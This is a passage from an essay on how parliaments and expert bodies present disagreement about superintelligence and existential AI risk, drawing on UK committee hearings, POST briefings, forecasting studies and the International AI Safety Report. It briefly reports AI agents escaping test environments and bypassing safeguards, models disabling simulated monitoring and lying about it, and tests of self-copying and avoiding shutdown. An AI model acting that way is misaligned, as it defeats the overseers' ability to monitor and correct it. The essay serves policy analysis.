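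An adviser then reads the research and interviews people from universities, industry, government and charities. According to *How to Write a Policy Briefing*, from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), a note involves tens of interviews, is reviewed by colleagues and outside experts, and typically takes three months in total. Under POST's *Editorial policy*, authors often include a range of opinions, none of which counts as the view of the author or the office. POST often starts work on a subject before it reaches the top of the political agenda, according to *Have you looked at POST's publications recently?*, a w4mp notice for MPs' staff.

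POST's notes on AI from before ChatGPT included *Automation and the Workforce* (2016), which discusses how machines might affect jobs, skills, education and inequality in the coming decades, and stresses how uncertain this is. *Interpretable machine learning* (2020) explains why it is hard to find out how a complex system reached its result, for example when it helps to choose job applicants or diagnose patients. It also covers techniques that make this easier and ways to hold the users of such systems to account, such as audits.

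Neither note aims to cover general AI. The second is still relevant to it, because engineers who could follow a model's reasoning could check the model for dangerous goals as well as bias against job applicants.

### The "Terminator" question

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016, after the government had failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses, according to its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). Only one witness, Owen Cotton-Barratt, came from an institute that studied existential risk. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Brundage also worked.

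At the first hearing, the Labour MP Graham Stringer half apologised for asking the "Terminator" question, whether AI might get out of control as it does in the film, even in the "middle distance". Four witnesses replied. Cotton-Barratt, on the next panel, answered a broader question about how close general-purpose machines were. The table is based on the committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2016).

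| Witness | Speaking for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Jennings | Royal Society working group on machine learning | Nobody in the room would be troubled by this in their lifetime |
| Rob Buckingham | RACE, a robotics centre | Unwise to rule it out over a very long time, but science fiction distracts from jobs and growth |
| Stephen Muggleton | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | Agreed that it was an awfully long way off |
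| Philip Nelson | Research Councils UK | The future is hard to predict, but good regulation would head off such scenarios |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Future of Humanity Institute | In surveys, the average expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps 10% within the 2020s |

An MP who was 35 at the hearing will be between 59 and 69 in the years the surveyed experts gave. Jennings was talking about a rogue weapons system, a more extreme idea than human-level AI, but he had also told the committee that general AI was "an extremely long way away". He may have been right despite the surveys. Cotton-Barratt himself warned that people who choose to work on AI may be too optimistic about it. The committee heard the two men on separate panels, so Jennings never had to respond to the survey figures.

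Nelson's answer was the weakest. Regulation can prevent a loss of control only if somebody knows how to check that a system is safe. A few minutes earlier, Jennings had said that scientists did not really know how to check this for software that keeps adapting, and Nelson had agreed.

Cotton-Barratt thought it was too early to settle the long-term questions and advised legislators not to try. But he said that when they made rules for the systems of the next few years, they should ask whether those rules would still work if the systems became far more capable. For example, a rule that an official must approve every decision a program makes is sensible if the program makes 50 decisions a day, but useless if it makes 50,000.

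### One paragraph and a commission

The committee's report, published in October 2016, discusses general AI in one paragraph of its introduction. The MPs write that nobody has developed it yet and that people disagree about whether it is possible and when it might arrive. They quote Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The paragraph leaves out the survey dates, which would help readers judge that warning.

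The chapter on ethics and law is more useful. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told the committee that there was no clear way to verify autonomous systems whose behaviour changes over time. The MPs mention DeepMind's work with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", the same research that de Ganay and Gillot drew on in France. They also cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from that June by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two American universities. Three members visited DeepMind, where they discussed "safe exploration", or letting a machine learn by trial and error without doing damage.

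The committee thought it was too soon for regulations covering the whole field. Its main proposal on ethics was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. Lawyers, philosophers, engineers, companies and members of the public would have seats. The commission would draw up principles and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress.

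That last task could have covered superintelligence, which worried some of the people behind the idea. The Future of Humanity Institute and three allied groups had asked for a commission modelled on the inquiry into IVF that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the early 1980s. Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory, and Parliament made this law in 1990. A similar limit for AI would have been close to what Metzinger later asked the EU for.

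Tech Monitor reported that the Turing Institute had offered to take a leading role. The government replied to the committee in January 2017, and the Royal Society (2017) published a comment by two academics who welcomed the government's signal that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation. But the government never set up the commission. The MPs had also followed Cotton-Barratt in calling Britain a world leader in thinking about AI's implications. His examples were his own Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a Cambridge centre on existential risk. Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

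### The Lords in 2018

The House of Lords appointed a special committee on AI, chaired by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones. Its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, came out in April 2018, three weeks after STOA's essays. Much of it is about Britain's place in the world. According to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), the peers accepted that Britain might be unable to match American and Chinese investment and thought Canada and Germany were better comparisons. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) quotes their warning that a country without a realistic role of its own would be "relegated to the role of a passive observer".

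The committee also proposed five principles for a code on AI. The fifth is that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. This rule is fairly clear for weapons but less helpful for a superintelligence, which, by Häggström's argument, could acquire this power without being given it.

The government responded to the Lords committee's report in June 2018. In their covering letter, the ministers Gyimah and James (2018) called the report timely and well informed. Wired-Gov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) calls the response broadly supportive and lists three bodies that would continue the work: a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and an AI Council. When the Lords debated the report that November, a minister recalled that Clement-Jones had given the government a mixed scorecard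 but had called its response a good start, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018).

The peers wanted Britain to convene a global summit by the end of 2019 to agree on a common framework for ethical AI. Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, after three changes of prime minister, but its subject was the safety of the most advanced models.

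### Can a POSTnote cover a risk nobody has observed?

POST's rules do not prevent it from summarising research on AI risk, which by 2016 included surveys of AI researchers, technical papers on safety and Bostrom's book. An author could report what the surveys found, who disagreed and why, without endorsing anyone. Cotton-Barratt did most of this in a single answer.

The lack of recommendations isn't much of an obstacle either. Members can learn that a risk may exist before anyone knows what to do about it, and an author who doesn't have to propose a remedy can describe a problem that has none. The Commons committee could make recommendations, but it gave general AI only one paragraph.

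Choosing subjects is more difficult. A proposed note on superintelligence has to compete with notes that members can use immediately, such as those on vaccines and distance learning that the board approved in the first months of the pandemic. If the board always chooses the more urgent subject, it will never cover one that is 20 years away, even if preparing for it takes 20 years.

Peer review also works differently here, because the case for worrying about superintelligence is mostly a chain of argument. Reviewers can check whether an author has quoted a survey correctly or described an experiment fairly, but when they disagree about a premise, they can't settle it by looking anything up. The safest thing for the author to write is then that experts disagree.

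That sentence is true, but a legislator can learn very little from it. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% and another at 20%. They disagree, but both think the risk is far too high. If the first expert instead put the chance at zero, the sentence would still be true, but the case for acting now would depend on which expert was right.

POST handles uncertainty better in one of its horizon-scanning articles, on automation. A section called "Key unknowns" says that the pace of adoption is hard to predict and then names what it is likely to depend on, including cost, regulation, public opinion and progress in batteries. Members can follow those developments themselves. Neither POST's four-page note nor Boucher's study has a similar list for general AI, though the note had room for one.

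### POST after ChatGPT

In December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, POST published a longer briefing explaining the new systems to members. In *Artificial intelligence: An explainer* (2023), Devyani Gajjar describes how models learn, what they can do and what drives their progress. She lists nine kinds of harm and ethical problem, with "potential existential risks" between the spread of false information and data security.

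The briefing's next chapter covers concerns under nine headings, including the environment, deepfakes and the working conditions of people who label data. None of the headings is existential risk. The following chapter, on perceptions, has a section on what the public thinks of AI and then at most a page on future forms of AI. In the overview, Gajjar writes that experts have varying views on "if, how and when" such systems are achievable.

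This is accurate, and an explainer has to cover a lot of ground. But filing future AI under perceptions suggests that it is a matter of attitude rather than a real concern like the supply of computer chips. Governments from 28 countries had just signed a declaration on the dangers of the most advanced models, and Gajjar mentions it in her account of government policy.

POST has since covered specific uses of AI. In January 2025, it published two notes on AI in mental healthcare, one about opportunities and the other about ethics and regulation, according to its list of publications.

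### The committees become more specific

Select committees were more willing to take a position. In August 2023, the Commons science committee listed an "existential challenge" among 12 problems in governing AI. In February 2024, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee went further in a report on large language models, judging it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years and highly likely that they would not within ten.

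Unlike the French rapporteurs' "medium term", this forecast has dates, and the first part runs out in February 2027. The wording is probably less reassuring than the peers intended, because British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of about 80 to 90%. Read that way, the forecast leaves a 10 to 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2034, and would be the most important sentence in the report. The peers instead wanted the government to concentrate on opportunities and more immediate risks. In her reply, the technology secretary Donelan (2024) agreed with them that language models would bring a transformation comparable to the invention of the internet.

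Two reports from the autumn of 2026 show how much committees still differ in what they examine. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, concentrates on discrimination, privacy and access to redress. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for disciplinary action. The committee wants an AI bill, and its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, called for a single regulator with the power to enforce the rules.

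Sobel was also campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. The next day, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Seventy is a small part of a Parliament with about 1,400 members in its two houses, but when the same subject came up in the Commons committee in 2016, an MP felt he should apologise for the question.

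The second report, *Guardrails for growth*, deals directly with advanced AI. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which published it on 18 November 2026, writes that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It refers to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. These are real, small-scale versions of what Stringer had asked about.

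The business committee lists ten gaps to fill, including independent checks of companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before a model's release, controls on how companies train models and use them internally, and a power to stop. Internal controls matter because a dangerous model could do harm before anyone outside the company had access to it. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, so a power to stop would come too late.

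## How can a parliament be shown what experts disagree about?

To make use of experts' disagreement about superintelligence, a legislator needs to know how far apart the experts' views are, how many experts hold each view, what their reasons are and where in the argument they start to disagree.

Experts' disagreements are easy to overlook when their overall estimates match. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 2% chance that superintelligence will arise this century and a 50% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Another puts the chance of superintelligence at 50% and the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe at 2%. Both put the overall risk at 1%, but they disagree about both of the probabilities behind it. Rapid progress in AI would alarm the first expert much more than the second, who would worry more about evidence that people cannot control what they build.

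### Six formats

The table lists six ways of presenting expert opinion, with an example of each, and shows what a legislator could learn from each about whether superintelligence will arise.

| Format and example | Range of views | How many experts hold each | Reasons | Where they part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side essays (STOA, 2018) | Wide, from "myth" to plausible catastrophe | Not stated | In full, from each author | Readers have to work it out |
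| Live panel (STOA workshop, 2017) | Wide | Not stated | Brief | Clear only if the speakers answer each other |
| Scenarios (STOA study, 2016) | None, since general AI was not among its subjects | Not stated | None | Not shown |
| Single-author synthesis (Boucher, 2020) | One main view, others mentioned | Survey dates in a footnote | The author's own in full, others' in brief | As the author sees it |
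| Short reviewed briefing (POST, 2023) | "Varying views" | Not stated | Very few | Not shown |
| Joint report with dissents (Bundestag, 2020) | Scientists disagree about how near machines can come to human abilities | Not stated | Very few | Nobody dissented on this |

Hardly any of these publications show legislators how many experts hold each view. Even Boucher's footnote gives only median dates, which don't show how many people think superintelligence will never come. Surveys can supply those numbers, but they usually leave out the experts' reasons, which a parliament also needs.

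Essays are the best way to show experts' reasons, because each author can build a whole argument. But an author can also ignore an opponent's best point. This is harder on a panel, though still possible. In Brussels, Pinker raised an objection that Häggström had answered minutes earlier. Panels also favour people who speak quickly and sound sure of themselves.

Scenarios show a range of futures rather than a range of expert opinion, and a reader cannot tell whether anyone considers them equally likely. A single author can weigh all the arguments by the same standard, but the reader then has to trust that author to be fair. Boucher, for instance, cited the dates that respondents gave in Müller and Bostrom's survey but left out their fears about the outcome.

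Only a joint report with dissents requires people to sign their disagreement, so anyone can count the dissenters. However, it records disagreement only among the people who took part. None of the commission's 38 members dissented on strong AI, perhaps because few of them thought it worth arguing about.

### False balance and false consensus

False balance means presenting two views as evenly matched when the evidence, or the great majority of experts, favours one of them. The best-known example is climate change. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published an analysis of 636 articles printed in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. In 53% of them, journalists gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it, although climate scientists were far from evenly divided.

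The opposite mistake is false consensus, which means presenting a disputed matter as settled. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how scientists assess risks in public, discusses an editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed worries about an all-powerful AI as "fearmongering narratives". The paper points out that some of the field's leading scientists, including Stuart Russell, have these worries, and that *Nature* cannot have had comparable expertise on the other side. It also argues that the bar for taking such a large risk seriously should be low. *Nature* was entitled to think that present harms deserve more attention, but the danger from an all-powerful AI could still be real.

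Which mistake a publication risks depends on how expert opinion is divided. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The field is therefore split, and it is fair to give space to both sides. Bentley's certainty that superintelligence will not arise looks much less typical, since the median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

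The 2018 collection by Bentley and colleagues mainly risked giving a false impression of consensus. STOA had looked for speakers from different disciplines, and only one of the four was a computer scientist. An MEP could easily conclude that the people who build AI know superintelligence is a myth and that only outsiders worry about it. The foreword made this more likely by repeating Bentley's verdict as fact.

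Counting the authors doesn't show how experts are divided either. Three of the four took the long-term dangers seriously, but STOA had not chosen them as a representative sample.

Choosing essayists by discipline also made the dispute harder to follow because, as Boucher noted, the disciplines lack a common language. Two computer scientists who disagreed, such as Bentley and Russell, would have shared most of their vocabulary, and readers could have seen that computer scientists disagree among themselves.

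### How readers react when experts disagree

Experiments by the psychologist Derek Koehler, published in 2016, suggest that printing the essays with a note on how many experts hold each view would not be enough. All participants saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from two of the experts, one on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling the issues on which the experts largely agreed from those on which they were split. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even when nearly all the experts agreed.

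Stating uncertainty seems to do less harm than officials often fear. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read facts about subjects such as immigration with the uncertainty included, and others read them without it. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than figures.

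Readers can also misunderstand words for probability. David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries how they interpreted the probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists had intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to what the scientists meant.

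All these participants were members of the public. Legislators may react differently because they have staff to help them and party positions to defend, but most of them are also lay readers on AI.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, has tried to find out exactly where people disagree about AI. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the collaboration, and a peer-reviewed version appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

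The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections, and the other two were specialists. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

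Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier spent 31. They argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

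| Question | Median sceptic | Median worrier |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people mentally in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
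| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Eight weeks of argument changed very little. Six worriers lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after GPT-4's release, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Their continued disagreement is hard to reconcile with a well-known theorem by Robert Aumann. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that, under this theorem, perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and all know one another's estimates cannot go on disagreeing.

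These participants started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worriers started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals.

The two groups nearly agreed about the arrival of very capable AI. They parted over what would happen next:

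- how long AI would take to get far beyond human abilities
- how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- how hard it would be to kill everyone
- how well society would respond

A reader of the 2018 essays would have thought that the main dispute was about whether such machines can exist at all, because that was where Bentley and Häggström parted. (AI that is better than people in 95% of fields might still fall short of superintelligence, but it is far beyond what Bentley expected.)

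The participants and researchers also proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to this question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

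The effect is so small partly because of arithmetic. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. A worrier at 25% might see a 20% chance of some very reassuring discovery. If making that discovery would lower the estimate to 6.2%, not making it must raise the estimate to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. A sceptic at 0.1% is even more constrained, and cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving to 1%.

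Knowing what kind of evidence each side wants is more useful to a parliament. Sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while worriers cared most about progress in alignment. Research that persuades one group may therefore leave the other unmoved. Politicians often discuss the economic effects of AI over the next few years, but learning what those effects are would not greatly change either group's view.

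The institute picked people for the study because they disagreed, so the figures don't show how opinion is divided among experts in general. Most of the sceptics were not AI specialists, and superforecasters' record of accuracy comes mainly from questions that resolve within two years. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so the experts were closer, but this is only one question.

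Many of the sceptics were also more worried than the label suggests. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Bengio chaired the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Its 96 contributing experts included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. Neither edition recommends policies.

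The first edition acknowledges that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". It reports that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI within the next several years, some consider it likely, and some see a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so serious. This shows a legislator the range of views, but not how many experts hold each one.

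The second edition explains more clearly where experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to differing views on what future AI will be able to do, whether it will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy it. They then review the evidence on each question. In laboratory tests, for example, models had switched off simulated monitoring and made false statements about it, but they could not yet work on their own for long enough to escape control.

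In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. This suggests that some of the doubt is about whether AI will reach that level, rather than what would follow if it did.

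The edition includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible and assigns them no probabilities. Unlike the scenarios in STOA's 2016 study, they describe how capable general-purpose AI would be by a certain date, so legislators can rule some out as time passes. The first scenario, in which AI's abilities remain largely unchanged after 2025, was already hard to defend by the autumn of 2026, when AI had solved several famous problems in mathematics.

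Bengio and colleagues mostly express confidence in ordinary words such as "plausible" and "unclear". The IPCC is stricter, rating its confidence in a finding on a five-level scale, from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. It can also state how likely an event is, using seven terms that each stand for a range of probabilities. "Likely", for instance, means at least 66%.

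A scale like this would suit AI quite well, because it would distinguish thin evidence from disagreement among experts. The first can call for more research and the second for a structured debate. But fixed terms don't remove politics, since delegates sometimes use the wording as a bargaining tool when governments approve the IPCC's reports.

Neither edition on AI has an annex of dissenting opinions. The UK government, which commissioned the first version, said that the interim text of May 2024 highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent", but the text does not name the people who disagreed. The UK government says that for the 2025 edition, the chair and writers considered all the reviewers' comments and included them where needed, so the chair and writers decided which objections readers would see.

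A newer UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, works in a similar way. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the members declare a "broad consensus" and add that nobody has to endorse every point. This probably makes it easier for scientists from rival countries to sign the same document, but a legislator can't tell which points a particular member rejects, as a member of the Bundestag could from the commission's signed dissents.

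### What a new collection would need

If STOA repeated its 2018 exercise, it could keep the essays, which gave readers something that committee reports rarely do. It should choose the authors for their positions on the question, including at least two AI researchers who disagree, and ask all of them the same things. For example:

1. How likely is it that superintelligence will exist by 2050, and by 2100?
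2. If it does, how likely are people to lose control of it permanently?
3. If they lose control, how likely is an existential catastrophe?
4. What could happen in the next five years that would change your answers most, and what would they be then?

Each answer should be a probability or a range, with reasons. Even a range as wide as 1% to 20% gives a legislator more information than "unlikely". Some authors will object that nobody can calculate such things, and several of the institute's forecasters said much the same about their own estimates. An author who answers 0% is claiming that no evidence could ever change their mind, and readers can judge that claim.

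The authors should also reply to one another. If each of four authors wrote a one-page reply to each of the other three, a collection of about 30 pages would grow by 12. Before criticising an argument, they should have to summarise it in a way its author accepts. Häggström's seven objections to Bentley would then have appeared in the collection instead of on a blog, and Bentley would have had a chance to answer them.

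An editor should add a survey of the wider field and, given Koehler's results, warn readers that four essays cannot show how opinion is divided. The editor could also sort the remaining disagreements. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on AI risk in a popular podcast, sorts the premises behind such disagreements into definitions, facts, causes and moral judgements. Authors can settle a dispute about definitions by agreeing on a glossary. Disputes about facts and causes need evidence, and the answers to the fourth question would show which evidence to look for. More research may not settle moral disputes. Members of parliament are as entitled as the experts to decide, for instance, whether preventing suffering in machines matters more than the good those machines might do.
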